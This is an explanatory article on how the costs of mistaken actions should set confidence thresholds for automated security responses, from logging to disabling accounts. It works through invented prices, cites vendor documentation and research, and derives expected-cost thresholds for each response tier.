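# How the cost of false positives should set thresholds for automated security responses

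## Automated security responses and the two ways they go wrong

Much of the security software that organisations use to detect attacks can also act without waiting for a person. It can send an alert, move a suspect file where it cannot run, cut a computer off from the network or suspend a user's account. These automated security responses go wrong when the software acts although there is no attack, or fails to act when there is one. Operators usually manage this by setting a threshold, the level of confidence the software must reach before it acts. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

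### From a suspicious event to an action

Suppose an employee opens an email attachment on a work laptop. The file starts mshta.exe, a program that comes with Windows, and mshta.exe contacts a web address that no other computer in the company has contacted. Attackers like to use mshta.exe because Microsoft signs it, which helps them get past controls that trust signed programs. Some companies also run old in-house tools through it, so the event could be the start of a break-in or routine work.

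A sensor on the laptop reports the event. The sensor is a program that records which processes start and which addresses they contact. Mail systems, sign-in services and network equipment also keep records. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioner reports of large companies that collect tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. Detection rules select the small share of events that deserves an alert.

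Software then scores the events the rules have picked out. One odd event rarely proves much, so the software combines events that concern the same person or machine. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) used one such scoring rule in a simulation of a large company's network. Each signal has a weight between 0 and 1, and signals that fire all the time weigh less. If the unusual program and the unfamiliar address each have a weight of 0.5, the first raises the laptop's risk from 0 to 0.5, and the second closes half of the remaining gap, raising it to 0.75. Without new signals, the risk halves every six hours. The software raises an alert when the risk reaches 0.7, provided that two signals agree or one of them weighs at least 0.5, so these two signals trigger an alert together but not separately. A risk of 0.75 on this scale does not necessarily mean that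 three in four such cases are attacks. Scores that do match the actual proportion of attacks are called calibrated, and producing them takes separate work.

Finally, a rule or a person decides whether to act. In Microsoft Defender, the company's family of security products, an automated investigation gives each piece of evidence a verdict of malicious, suspicious or no threats found. The response then depends on a setting the customer controls, which Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes as ranging from full automation to none. Between the two, a customer can require human approval for every file, only for files in operating-system folders, or for everything outside temporary folders. If nobody approves an action within seven days, it lapses as though someone had rejected it. The folder settings already make a rough allowance for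 the harm a mistake can cause, since removing the wrong file from the Windows directory can do far more damage than removing one from a folder of temporary downloads. Other vendors offer a similar choice. Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* describes a rule that isolates a computer with a high-severity infection, either at once or after an administrator agrees.

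### What each response tier does

The available actions form an ordered set of response tiers, from ones that nobody notices to ones that stop a person working.

Logging is the mildest response. The software records the event and does nothing else, so there is nothing to undo. The record can later help someone reconstruct how an intruder got in.

Notification sends an alert to a person, usually an analyst in the security operations centre, the team that watches a company's systems. Sometimes the laptop's user sees a message too. Notification doesn't interrupt work on the laptop or stop an attack. An analyst can undo a mistaken alert by closing it, but has to read it first. Ndichu and colleagues report that when analysts face a steady flow of bad alerts, they write rules that suppress whole classes of alerts and skim the rest by severity label.

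Quarantine moves a suspect file to a place on the computer where it can do no harm. The user can restore it, though Microsoft notes that its Defender app deletes quarantined files after 90 days if nobody does anything. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a file*, the version for companies also stops the running program, deletes traces such as registry keys (entries in the Windows settings database), and notifies the employee that the file is gone. To restore the file, an administrator runs a command on each affected computer, and a single quarantine order can cover up to 1,000 devices. The command can fail for a file from a shared network folder, because the computer may no longer have the credentials to reach the folder.

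Host isolation blocks the laptop's network traffic except for its connection to the security service, which continues to monitor it. The employee immediately loses access to shared files and web applications, and also to email and chat unless the company has chosen to leave them connected. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, Windows users see a message explaining the loss of connection, while users of other systems see none. An analyst can release the laptop at any time with a button, but computers that reach the internet through a web proxy may fail to recover. For Windows machines that stop responding, Microsoft supplies a script that forces the release. Isolating a server that runs Microsoft's Hyper-V also cuts off every virtual machine it hosts. Trend Micro, another security vendor, warns that some response actions on critical machines could obstruct key operations,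 and recommends exempting those machines.

Disabling an account suspends it in the company's user directory. Isolation affects one machine, whereas a disabled account cannot sign in from any device. An administrator reverses this by enabling the account again. Defender also has a milder action, which Microsoft calls containing a user. The account stays active in the directory, but protected computers refuse the kinds of incoming connection that attackers use to spread. This restriction ends automatically within five days.

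Microsoft says a security team can undo all of Defender's automatic containment actions. Undoing one restores the connection or account, but the employee has still lost hours. Microsoft also warns that releasing a machine or account too early could let an attacker resume, so the employee has to wait while someone investigates.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is an alarm, or an action taken on it, where there was no attack. A false negative is an attack that the system missed or did not act on. Take 10,000 events like the one on the laptop, with invented counts:

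| | Real attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 90 | 99 |
| No alarm | 1 | 9,900 | 9,901 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases examined that are attacks, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, here 90 of 9,990, or about 0.9%. Precision is the share of alarms that are for real attacks, here 9 of 99, or about 9%. The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse, and a vendor can truthfully advertise either. This software catches nine in ten attacks and raises no alarm for more than 99% of harmless events, but an action triggered by every alarm would still hit ten harmless laptops for each compromised one.

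Real figures can be more lopsided. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large security operations centre, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. That percentage is the precision of the detection rules, and it is also the base rate for the software or analyst that examines the alerts next.

The threshold is the probability of a real attack above which the system acts. Raising it usually reduces false positives but increases false negatives. With a higher threshold, the software in the table might raise only eight alarms, six of them real. Precision would rise to 75%, but missed attacks would increase from one to four.

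Canale measured how many attacks are missed when false positives are limited. In its simulation, rules that match single events against known bad patterns found 73% of attacks while raising 4,640 false positives a day. When the cut-off was strict enough to allow only 100 a day, they found 1%. Better detection methods reduce this loss but don't eliminate it. The strongest method, which links signals across people and machines, found 65% of attacks while raising at most one false positive a day. That is a best case, because every simulated system kept complete records. On real sign-in logs, the same methods found almost no attacks within a comparable limit. A language model that reviewed the alerts removed 90% of the false positives it saw, but also 31 to 44% of the real attacks.

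For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. False positives have long dominated the work of security teams, but the practitioners said that as they delegate more to language models, they are increasingly concerned about missing attacks because staff rely on the models too much.

### Why organisations automate

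The main argument for letting software act on alarms, even when most of them may be false, is speed. An attacker who controls one laptop can steal passwords and move to other machines while an alert sits in a queue. Microsoft at first required human approval for all of Defender's automated repairs. It later changed the default, explaining that customers on the old setting had remained at high risk because actions waited so long for approval. Microsoft also reports that customers with full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers with less automation. This is limited evidence for full automation, because customers who choose it may differ in other ways and the comparison doesn't count harmless files removed.

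A more recent example of automated isolation comes from QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. Microsoft published an account of the incident, which CyberExperts retold in August (2026). A user opened a malicious file, which started mshta.exe and fetched more code from the attacker's server. Two of Defender's detection engines raised alarms within the same second. Over the next 102 seconds, the software combined the alarms into one incident, found no sign of spread to other machines and selected isolation. The device was isolated 26 seconds later, 128 seconds after the first detection. No person took part, and the QNET analyst who opened the incident found the machine already cut off.

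Few security teams could match that speed by hand at any hour of the day. The case is weaker evidence about the outcome. The response time is measured from detection, and Microsoft's account is inconsistent about when the file was opened. Its timeline says between 08:30 and 09:22, while a later table says about 09:23:20. If the timeline is right, the attacker had between one minute and 53 minutes before the first alarm. The attacker's second-stage code was also already running when Defender detected it, so isolation cut the code off from its operator but did not keep it out. Microsoft observed no further malicious activity and suggests that waiting for human review could have allowed stolen credentials and a lasting foothold. That is plausible, but nobody can check it. Above all, Microsoft sells the feature and chose to report this case, and one success doesn't show how many harmless computers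 the feature has isolated.

### One cut-off for unequal mistakes

If a calibrated score puts the probability of a real attack on the employee's laptop at 70%, and the company has set a single cut-off of 90% for every response, the software only logs the event. That caution is easy to defend for disabling the account, since three in ten employees in this position would lose access to everything for no reason. But it makes little sense to withhold a notification that would be right seven times in ten just to save an analyst a few minutes of reading.

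If the cut-off is lowered to 50%, the analyst gets the alert, but the software also disables accounts when the detection is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. No single number suits both actions, because a mistaken lockout does much more harm than a mistaken alert. A single number is still attractive because it is simple to explain and audit, and Microsoft holds containment actions as a group to one figure, a precision of 99%.

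The tiers also differ in what they achieve when the attack is real. A notification alone stops nothing until somebody reads it. Isolating the laptop stops an intruder from reaching other machines through it, but a password the intruder has already copied still works elsewhere. Disabling the account stops the password from working but leaves the malicious code running on the laptop. Microsoft says of its own product that acting on only the device or only the user leaves gaps.

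If the attachment was harmless, the response hurts the employee and anyone who depends on their work. Quarantine might leave them without one document for an hour. Isolation lets them keep typing but stops them from sending anything until an analyst investigates, and disabling their account also locks them out of work email on their phone. The harm from the same action also depends on the day. A payroll clerk who loses access on a quiet morning can catch up after lunch, but if it happens on payday, the whole staff may wait for their wages.

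## Estimating what a mistaken action costs

The payroll clerk's quiet morning and payday differ in how many people have to wait, and for how long. A company can estimate both, and together they make up much of what it loses when software acts on a harmless event:

false-positive cost = people affected × hourly loss per person × hours interrupted + fixed recovery cost

Suppose a mistaken isolation of the employee's laptop holds up three people for five hours. Each lost hour costs the company $100 per person, and an analyst spends $300 worth of time investigating and releasing the machine. The mistake costs 3 × 5 × $100 + $300, or $1,800. It is easy to leave someone out when counting the people affected.

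### Listing the losses

Mistakenly blocking a machine or account affects the person who loses access and everyone and everything else that depends on it. Colleagues may be waiting for a file, and a program may sign in with the employee's account every night. Even the people who built the network can be surprised by these dependencies. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, tested automated defenders on a practice network of 37 virtual machines. They first let the defenders remove user accounts, but dropped that action because the simulated attacker mostly took over the root account, which has full control of a machine, and removing that account broke the machine.

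The hourly loss is usually lower or higher than the employee's wage. An employee whose computer is isolated but who can still draft a report loses only part of an hour's work. If a salesperson cannot take orders, the company loses those orders as well as the hour's work.

The interruption lasts from the action until work resumes, including any time before somebody notices. The formula uses the average duration, which can be much longer than the typical one. If analysts release nine laptops after one hour and forget the tenth for 31 working hours, the average is four hours.

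*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (Iannacone and Bridges, 2019) gives default costs for the labour of checking and reversing an action. It puts an analyst's time at $70 an hour, including benefits and overhead. A first look at an alert takes ten minutes, and Iannacone and Bridges assume that half of all alerts then need another two hours from a more senior analyst, for an average of about $80 per alert. A few security teams told them that about 90% of alerts go on to the second stage, which would raise the average to about $138. Cleaning up after a real incident adds about $400 for six hours' work. These defaults assume that employees lose little or nothing, which Iannacone and Bridges acknowledge may be untrue in some organisations. It is certainly untrue of isolation, so a company that used the defaults unchanged would leave out the hours its employees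 lose.

Recovery also costs more when the undo command fails, as can happen with files quarantined from shared folders. If one restoration in 20 fails and each failure costs $400 in labor to repair, a mistaken quarantine costs an extra $20 on average.

A mistaken action can also cause a loss of evidence. AWS's *Containment*, part of the Amazon cloud company's guide to handling incidents, lists criteria from the US standards institute NIST for choosing how to contain an attack, including the need to preserve evidence, the availability of services, and the time and resources required. Even when there was no attack, an analyst needs evidence to establish that the event was harmless. In the first version of their blocking action, Nyberg and colleagues cut a machine off from the rest of the network, including the system that collected its alerts. An analyst trying to clear a harmless laptop would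 have had nothing new to look at, and the employee would have waited longer.

Lost trust is the hardest cost to estimate. Analysts may start suppressing alerts, and a manager whose team has lost a day's work may demand an exemption from automated responses. In both cases the harm comes later, when a real attack gets through.

### Damage, response and penalty

Lee, Fan and colleagues (2002), in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, built a model around three prices. Damage cost is what an attack does if nobody stops it. Response cost covers the labour and downtime of acting on an alarm. Penalty cost is the extra harm from treating a legitimate event as an attack. All three are in points, and the paper gives base values for the first two by type of attack. Some of them are:

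| Type of attack | Damage cost | Response cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Someone with an ordinary login takes full control of the machine | 100 | 40 |
| An outsider takes full control over the network | 100 | 60 |
| An outsider gains an ordinary login, for example by guessing a password | 50 | 20 |
| An attacker crashes a system with a single malicious event | 30 | 10 |
| An attacker runs a simple probe for information | 2 | 5 |

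The model multiplies the damage by the target's importance, which the paper calls criticality. Firewalls, routers and name servers get 5 points, mail and web servers 4, Unix workstations 2, and Windows workstations 1. An attack that crashes a firewall therefore does 150 points of damage, and the same attack on a Unix workstation does 60.

The cost of a false positive is the cost of the response plus a penalty. Lee and colleagues suggest setting the penalty equal to the damage from an attack that makes the machine unavailable, since a mistaken response can also make it unavailable to its users. Suppose the software mistakes routine work on a Windows workstation for an attempt to take full control. If the response costs 40 and the penalty is 30, the mistake costs 70. On a mail server, where both values are four times as high, it costs 280.

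Under their rule, the software responds when the damage cost is at least as high as the response cost, and otherwise only logs the event. It responds to an apparent takeover from an ordinary login, where the damage cost is 100 and the response cost is 40, but only logs a simple probe, where they are 2 and 5. The rule doesn't weigh the probability of an attack, so an alarm with a 1% chance of being real gets the same response as one with a 99% chance. The detection software does require a minimum precision before it labels an event an attack, but that minimum is based on its accuracy on past data, not on costs. The rule also leaves out the penalty, which is counted only afterwards, when someone adds up the cost of the system's mistakes.

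Criticality can also drop out of the decision. Lee and colleagues suggest that a company can multiply the response cost by the same criticality points as the damage. For a takeover of a firewall, the company would then compare damage of 500 with a response cost of 200, which leads to the same decision as comparing 100 with 40. A rule that used the probability and the penalty could treat the firewall differently from the workstation, for instance if blocking the firewall by mistake would stop the whole company.

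The paper's test shows little about false positives. Lee and colleagues trained their detectors on 80% of seven weeks of traffic from a simulated military network and tested them on the rest. Responding to every predicted attack cost 27,105 to 28,255 points in total, depending on the detector. Responding only when the rule allowed it cost 24,646 to 25,776, about 9% less. The detectors misclassified fewer than 0.2% of events, so the saving came mainly from not responding to attacks that would do little damage. The size of the saving also depends on how many such attacks the data contained, and Iannacone and Bridges report criticism that conspicuous but low-impact attacks made up a large share of this dataset.

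Lee and colleagues warn against trying to put an exact figure on everything. They cite earlier work on risk analysis which found that such attempts usually mislead, because some losses can't be expressed as money or probabilities. They recommend judging relative sizes instead, starting from a decision the company has already made. If it is sure that it should ignore probes, and a probe does 2 points of damage, responding to one must cost more than 2 points, perhaps 20. This makes the company's judgements consistent with one another, but it cannot show whether the first decision was wrong.

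### Words, powers of ten and halves

Later systems also use relative costs, but on different scales. *Survivor* (Chevalier, Plaquin and colleagues, 2019) describes a Linux prototype that restores a compromised service, such as a website, and then removes some of its privileges so that an attacker cannot do the same damage again. An administrator rates the cost of each response in words, as none, very low, low, moderate, high, very high or critical. The software must never use a response rated critical. For a web server, losing the ability to accept visitors is critical, while losing the ability to write to disk is only high, because people can still read the site.

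Chevalier and colleagues chose words because they assumed that companies lack accurate asset values and records of past intrusions. To compare responses, the software converts the words to numbers, from 0 for none through 0.1 for very low and 0.5 for moderate to 0.9 for very high and 1 for critical. On this scale, a very high cost is only nine times a very low one, a ratio that the administrator who chose the words never sees. Locking out a department could actually cost hundreds of times more than sending a notification that nobody reads.

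The prototype takes the detector's confidence into account. In one test on a code-hosting service, the software reacted to a false alarm about ransomware, which encrypts files and holds them for payment. The detector considered the attack very unlikely, so the software chose a less disruptive response. It stopped users from saving changes to the most important projects but still let them sign in and copy all the code. If the detector had considered the attack very likely, the settings in the paper would have made nearly the whole disk read-only, so that nobody could save changes to any project and new users could not register.

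*REACT* (Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that responds to attacks on cars. Each response gets a rating of 0, 1, 10 or 100 for its effect on availability, and another on the same scale for its effect on performance. Its cost is the weighted sum of the two ratings. With both weights set to 1, a response with a medium effect on availability (10) and a low effect on performance (1) costs 11. In one version of the system, a response qualifies only if its cost is lower than the impact of the attack.

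Powers of ten suit rough estimates, because experts can often agree that one interruption is about ten times worse than another even when they can't agree on a figure for either. They also preserve large differences that the verbal scale loses. In REACT, the impact of an attack depends partly on the car's surroundings, such as its speed and the objects nearby, but the cost of a response does not. Restarting a control unit is more dangerous on a motorway than in a car park, so the people who configure the system have to account for this through the weights or by setting conditions for when a response may run. Hamad and colleagues also assume that the detector is reliable enough to need no handling of false positives, so although their scale can rate the interruption from a mistaken restart, their system does not account for the chance that a restart is a mistake.

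Nyberg and colleagues rate the availability of each type of machine from 1 to 5. The penalty for shutting a machine down is its full rating, and the penalty for blocking its connections to other parts of the network is half that. The penalty recurs at every time step while the action lasts, so longer interruptions add up to a larger penalty. The factor of one half is an assumption. It might suit an employee who works mostly with files stored on a laptop, but someone who works in a web application all day loses nearly as much from a blocked connection as from a shutdown.

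An outside party that had also designed the network's functions assigned the ratings. It gave employees' computers 5 and the web server 2, whereas Lee and colleagues gave a Windows workstation 1 and a web server 4. Both sets of ratings can be right for their own networks, so a company that copied either one could reverse its own priorities.

In this study, false alarms became expensive once the network included simulated staff sending email and opening files. One defender acted on every sign of an attack. Against an attacker that headed straight for the payroll server, its actions cost an average of 3,790 points without the staff and 8,046 with them. Damage from the attack brought the total with staff to 9,525, compared with 2,883 for doing nothing. The most cautious automated defender's total was 5,812, also more than doing nothing. Three people given the same task averaged 2,956, mainly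 because they acted on fewer false alarms. These results depend on the prices set for actions and attack damage. Based on the study's averages, attacks would have had to be more than three times as costly for the cautious defender to do better than no defence, assuming that both sides behaved as before.

### When a mild action costs more

The response tiers run from logging to disabling an account, but their costs don't always rise in that order. One mistaken notification at $80 is cheap, but 125 of them cost $10,000, which may be more than locking one employee out for a day. Iannacone and Bridges treat the cost of checking alerts as proportional to their number, and in their examples the number of false positives changed total costs drastically. A company that is considering a lower alert threshold should therefore multiply the cost of one alert by the number it expects.

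A quarantine can also do more harm than a lockout if it is applied to the wrong program. LevelBlue's *Stories from the SOC* describes a case from a customer whose systems LevelBlue monitors. One evening, the security product SentinelOne stopped and quarantined a program on a server because its behaviour looked like an attempt to avoid detection. The program automated business processes and had been running on that server for months. The next morning, the customer complained that it was critical to the business and should never be stopped. LevelBlue could not explain exactly why the verdict had changed, since SentinelOne keeps its method secret, but suggested that an update to the program or to the detection model could have caused it.

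This is a first-hand account, but LevelBlue sells monitoring by human analysts, so it has an interest in the lesson it draws. LevelBlue doesn't say how much money was lost or how long the program was down. The case still shows that a single quarantine can interrupt a program a business considers critical. If 40 people depend on such a program and lose three hours each at $100 an hour, the mistake costs $12,000, not counting the work of restoring the file. Mistakenly disabling the account of an employee on holiday might waste only the few minutes it takes to enable it again.

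The number of machines matters in the same way, because the formula applies to everyone an action affects. One bad rule can quarantine the same harmless file on machines across a company.

### Prices for the employee's laptop

The rest of the worked example uses the following invented figures. Each tier includes the ones before it, so isolating the laptop also means quarantining the file and notifying an analyst. The false-positive cost applies if the attachment is harmless, and the remaining loss applies if the attack is real.

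| Response tier | False-positive cost | Remaining loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Log | $0 | $100,000 |
| Notify | $20 | $60,000 |
| Quarantine | $200 | $35,000 |
| Isolate | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Disable account | $10,000 | $4,000 |

Logging costs nothing here because the company pays to store its records whether or not it suspects an attack. A notification takes an analyst about 17 minutes, or $20 at $70 an hour. This is below the $80 average because the example assumes that a quick look is enough to resolve the alert. Quarantine adds $100 for an hour of the employee's time and $80 for the work of restoring the file. Isolation adds the $1,800 from the start of this section. Disabling the account adds $8,000, assuming that ten more people lose seven hours each because they need the employee's approvals, and that restoring access everywhere takes $1,000 of labour.

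The second column falls because each tier stops more of the attack. If the software only logs the event, the attacker carries on until somebody notices, at an expected loss of $100,000. A notification reduces this to $60,000 because an analyst will sometimes read it in time. Quarantine removes the attachment but may miss code that the attachment has already fetched, so the expected loss is still $35,000. Isolation and account disablement stop most of the rest of the attack, leaving $4,000 for whatever the attacker took before the software acted.

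A real attack also interrupts work, and Lee and colleagues add the response cost even when the alarm is right. The remaining losses in the table exclude that cost. Once the company discovers a real compromise, it has to clean the laptop and reset the password, whichever tier of response it used first. The example assumes this disruption is the same for every tier, so including it would not change which tier is best.

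The $100,000 is an average over many attacks of this kind, most of which would end with one rebuilt laptop. Iannacone and Bridges cite a 2018 industry estimate that a data breach cost an average of $4.25 million when the company took more than 30 days to contain it. If about one compromised laptop in 42 led to a breach of that size and the others cost little, the average would be about $100,000. A company that thinks the chance is one in 400 should use about $10,000 instead, so it is more important to estimate this chance accurately than the cost of an analyst's hour.

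Iannacone and Bridges argue that rough cost estimates are enough to rank similar tools correctly, provided that every tool is judged with the same estimates. That is true if one tool is better in every respect. But if one raises more false alarms and the other misses more attacks, the ranking depends on the cost of a false alarm relative to the cost of a breach. The choice between response tiers depends on the same comparison, so a company should record a low and a high estimate for each entry and check whether its decision changes between them.

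The table leaves out lost trust, but a company can add a rough figure for it. Suppose each mistaken isolation raises by one percentage point the chance that staff will ignore one later notification of a real attack. Reading that notification would have saved $40,000 on average, the difference between the first two remaining losses. The lost trust then adds $400 to the cost of a mistaken isolation, raising it from $2,000 to $2,400.

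## Turning costs into thresholds

For each response tier, the price table lists a false-positive cost and a remaining loss. Which one the company pays depends on whether the attack is real, and the software has only p, the probability that it is. Getting a trustworthy p is a separate problem, so we assume for now that the score is calibrated.

### A threshold for one action

Suppose the company can only log the event or isolate the laptop. Logging costs nothing if the attachment is harmless and $100,000 if the attack is real, so its expected cost is p × $100,000. Isolation costs $2,000 if the attachment is harmless and leaves a loss of $10,000 if the attack is real, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × $2,000 + p × $10,000.

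Let C be the false-positive cost, here $2,000, and B the loss that the action averts when the attack is real, here $100,000 − $10,000, or $90,000. Isolation is the cheaper choice when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

The left side is what the company expects to save by acting, and the right side is what it expects to waste. Multiplying out the right side gives C − p × C. Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, and dividing by B + C gives the threshold:

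p* = C / (C + B)

For isolation, p* is 2,000 / 92,000, which is about 2.2%, or one in 46. Isolating 46 laptops at exactly this probability wastes $90,000 on the 45 harmless ones and saves $90,000 on the one that is compromised. At any higher probability, isolation saves the company more than it wastes.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, put this rule into the form that machine learning now uses. A cost matrix has a row for each decision and a column for each true state, and the best decision is the row with the lowest expected cost. With two decisions and two states, the four entries determine a single threshold. Multiplying every entry by ten doesn't change the threshold. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, show that adding the same amount to every entry in one column doesn't change it either, which is why the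 price table could leave out the cost of cleaning up after a real attack.

Elkan sets two conditions for a cost matrix to make sense. Acting on a harmless case must cost more than leaving it alone, and missing a real attack must cost more than acting on it. If only the first condition fails, the company should isolate every laptop, and if only the second fails, it should isolate none.

A matrix can meet both conditions and still be wrong if whoever filled it in measured the entries from different starting points. Elkan's example is the matrix published with a set of German loan applications. It puts the cost of refusing a good customer at 1, for the lost profit, and the cost of refusing a bad customer at 0. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same money afterwards whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries should be equal. The profit belongs in the matrix once,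 as a gain from lending to a good customer. A security team makes a similar mistake if it counts the $100,000 an attack costs as a cost of logging and also counts the $90,000 isolation saves as a gain from isolation. That counts most of the damage twice, raises B to $190,000 and lowers the threshold from 2.2% to 1%.

Most machine-learning software aims to be right as often as possible, which means acting whenever the estimated probability of a threat is above 50%. This suits a company only if a false alarm and a missed threat cost the same. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) compares two detectors on 100 cases, 20 of them real, where a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 9. One detector never raises an alarm, so it is right 80% of the time, but its 20 misses cost 180 units. The other is right only 65% of the time, but its 5 misses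 and 30 false alarms cost 75 units.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply the formula to the choice between investigating an alert and closing it. They set the cost of a missed attack at ten times that of a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or 9.09%. They report that, in simulations on public network data, this threshold reduced costs by orders of magnitude compared with investigating only alerts scored above 70%. Some of that gain was guaranteed, because they scored the rules with the same ten-to-one costs they had used to set the threshold. They also added a safety rule that sends uncertain alerts, those scored between 45% and 55%, for investigation. Those alerts are already above the 9.09% threshold, so they would go to an analyst anyway. The band would make sense around 9%, where the decision is close.

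The base rate affects p but doesn't appear in the formula, so two companies with the same costs should use the same threshold even if attackers target one of them ten times as often. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, argue for the same principle in weather warnings. If a missed storm costs 0.7 and a false alarm 0.3, the forecaster should warn above 30%, however common storms are. Some popular measures of forecasting skill reward a different policy. For example, a forecaster who chooses only whether to warn does best on the Gerrity score by warning whenever the probability exceeds the base rate. For an event that happens less than 1% of the time, that would mean warning at a 1% chance, and the public would get many false alarms.

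### Choosing among several tiers

The company needs to know which of the five tiers is cheapest at each probability p. The expected cost of a tier is (1 − p) × its false-positive cost + p × its remaining loss. Plotted against p, this is a straight line from the false-positive cost at p = 0 to the remaining loss at p = 1. The line for logging rises from $0 to $100,000, while the line for disabling the account falls from $10,000 to $4,000. Under the best policy, the company uses the tier whose line is lowest at the current p and switches tiers where that line crosses another.

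The crossing point between two neighbouring tiers comes from the same algebra as before, applied to the differences between them:

threshold = added false-positive cost / (added false-positive cost + added loss averted)

Moving from quarantine to isolation adds $1,800 to the cost of a mistake and averts another $25,000 if the attack is real. The threshold is 1,800 / 26,800, or 6.7%. The others follow in the same way:

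| Move up to | Added false-positive cost | Added loss averted | Threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Notify | $20 | $40,000 | 0.05% |
| Quarantine | $180 | $25,000 | 0.7% |
| Isolate | $1,800 | $25,000 | 6.7% |
| Disable account | $8,000 | $6,000 | 57% |

For a laptop with a 10% chance of compromise, isolation has the lowest expected cost at $2,800, compared with $3,680 for quarantine and $9,400 for disabling the account. At 70%, disabling the account is cheapest at $5,800, compared with $7,600 for isolation. Three in ten of those lockouts would be mistaken, but at these prices they cost less than the attacks that isolation would only partly stop. A single cut-off of 90% would allow only logging at this probability, with an expected cost of $70,000.

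The threshold for an action should come from comparing it with the best available alternative, which isn't always doing nothing. Disabling the account costs $10,000 if it is a mistake and averts $96,000 compared with logging if the attack is real, so if logging were the only alternative, the company should disable accounts above a probability of 9.4%. But if isolation is also available, it would avert $90,000 of that $96,000. Disabling the account instead of isolating would cost another $8,000 per mistake and save only another $6,000 per attack. At a probability of 20%, disabling the account costs $8,800 on average, compared with $20,000 for logging and $3,600 for isolation.

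Liu, Yao and Li (2011) prove in *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets* that, with three actions, the threshold between the first and third lies between the other two thresholds if the middle action is best at some probability. The company can therefore ignore the threshold between the first and third actions. The paper is about drilling for oil, where the middle action is to investigate further before deciding. With its figures, one type of oilfield is worth investigating when the chance of oil is between 17% and 40%, and another only when it is between 62% and 65%.

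*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies the neighbour formula to household robots that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. If the instruction is safe, the robot is penalised 1 point for asking and 4 for refusing. If it is unsafe, the penalty is 20 points for carrying it out, 2 for asking and none for refusing. Asking instead of acting therefore adds 1 point when the instruction is safe and saves 18 when it is unsafe, so the robot should ask once the chance of danger exceeds 1/19, or about 5%. Refusing instead of asking adds 3 points when the instruction is safe and saves 2 when it is unsafe, so the robot should refuse only when that chance is above 60%.

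Derner also tried giving a language model the cost table and asking it to name the lowest-cost action. On household instructions, the calculated thresholds did significantly better than this prompt with all six model set-ups tested. Against three simpler methods, including the prompt, they won 9 of 18 comparisons when the robot and its surroundings were new, and never did significantly worse. The thresholds don't account for all of this advantage, since Derner had fitted the system's probabilities on 432 labelled instructions and the prompted models had seen none. Whatever the effect on accuracy, keeping costs separate from probabilities lets an operator change a cost and update the thresholds immediately, without retraining.

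### Tiers that are never best

Some tiers are not the best response at any probability. Suppose the suspect attachment is a program that the employee and two colleagues need, so a mistaken quarantine leaves all three idle for most of the day and costs $1,500. Isolation still costs $2,000, because most of the working hours it would take away are already lost to the quarantine. Under the formula, the threshold for moving from notification to quarantine is now 5.6%, and the threshold for moving from quarantine to isolation is 2%. The thresholds are out of order, so whenever the probability is high enough to make quarantine better than notification, isolation is better than quarantine.

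The company should drop quarantine as a separate stopping point and compare notification directly with isolation. Moving from notification to isolation adds $1,980 and averts $50,000, which gives a threshold of 3.8%. At that probability, notification and isolation each cost about $2,300 on average, while quarantine costs about $2,770.

With these remaining losses, quarantine has a range where it is the best response only if a mistake costs less than $1,010. That limit also depends on whether the interruptions overlap. If isolation wasted $1,800 on top of the $1,500, for a total of $3,300, quarantine would be best between 5.6% and 6.7%. A company that adds up its costs carelessly could therefore make the wrong decision about whether to keep the quarantine tier.

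Elkan describes a simpler test: a decision is never needed if another costs no more in every case. In Derner's robot example, an instruction is either clear or ambiguous, and asking costs less than refusing in both cases, so the robot should never refuse. This test would not rule out the $1,500 quarantine, which is cheaper than isolation when the attachment is harmless and cheaper than notification when the attack is real. But the quarantine never has the lowest expected cost, so a company needs to check the order of its thresholds as well as look for tiers that are worse in every case.

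### The same action on a critical server

*SecODD* (2026), a proposal for defining the conditions in which automated defenders may act, includes a hypothetical example of a false positive. Software detects many files being renamed on a critical application server, classifies this as ransomware and isolates the server. The renaming is part of an approved migration, and the isolation disrupts a service that customers use.

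Suppose that isolating such a server by mistake costs $200,000 more than a quarantine, and that isolation averts the same $25,000 as on the laptop. The software isn't allowed to disable the server's accounts, so isolation is the strongest action available. The threshold for isolation is then 200,000 / 225,000, or 88.9%. The software should isolate the laptop when the chance of an attack is one in 15, but leave the server connected until the chance reaches almost nine in ten.

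The threshold depends on the $25,000 figure, and an attack on a critical server usually does more damage than one on a laptop. If isolation averted $2 million, the threshold would fall to 9.1%. If the loss averted grew by the same factor as the cost of a mistake, the threshold would return to 6.7%. The company therefore can't decide whether to raise or lower the threshold just because a machine is critical. It needs to know both the cost of a mistake and the loss averted. A server that is expensive to switch off but holds little of value to an attacker should get a much higher threshold than one full of customer records.

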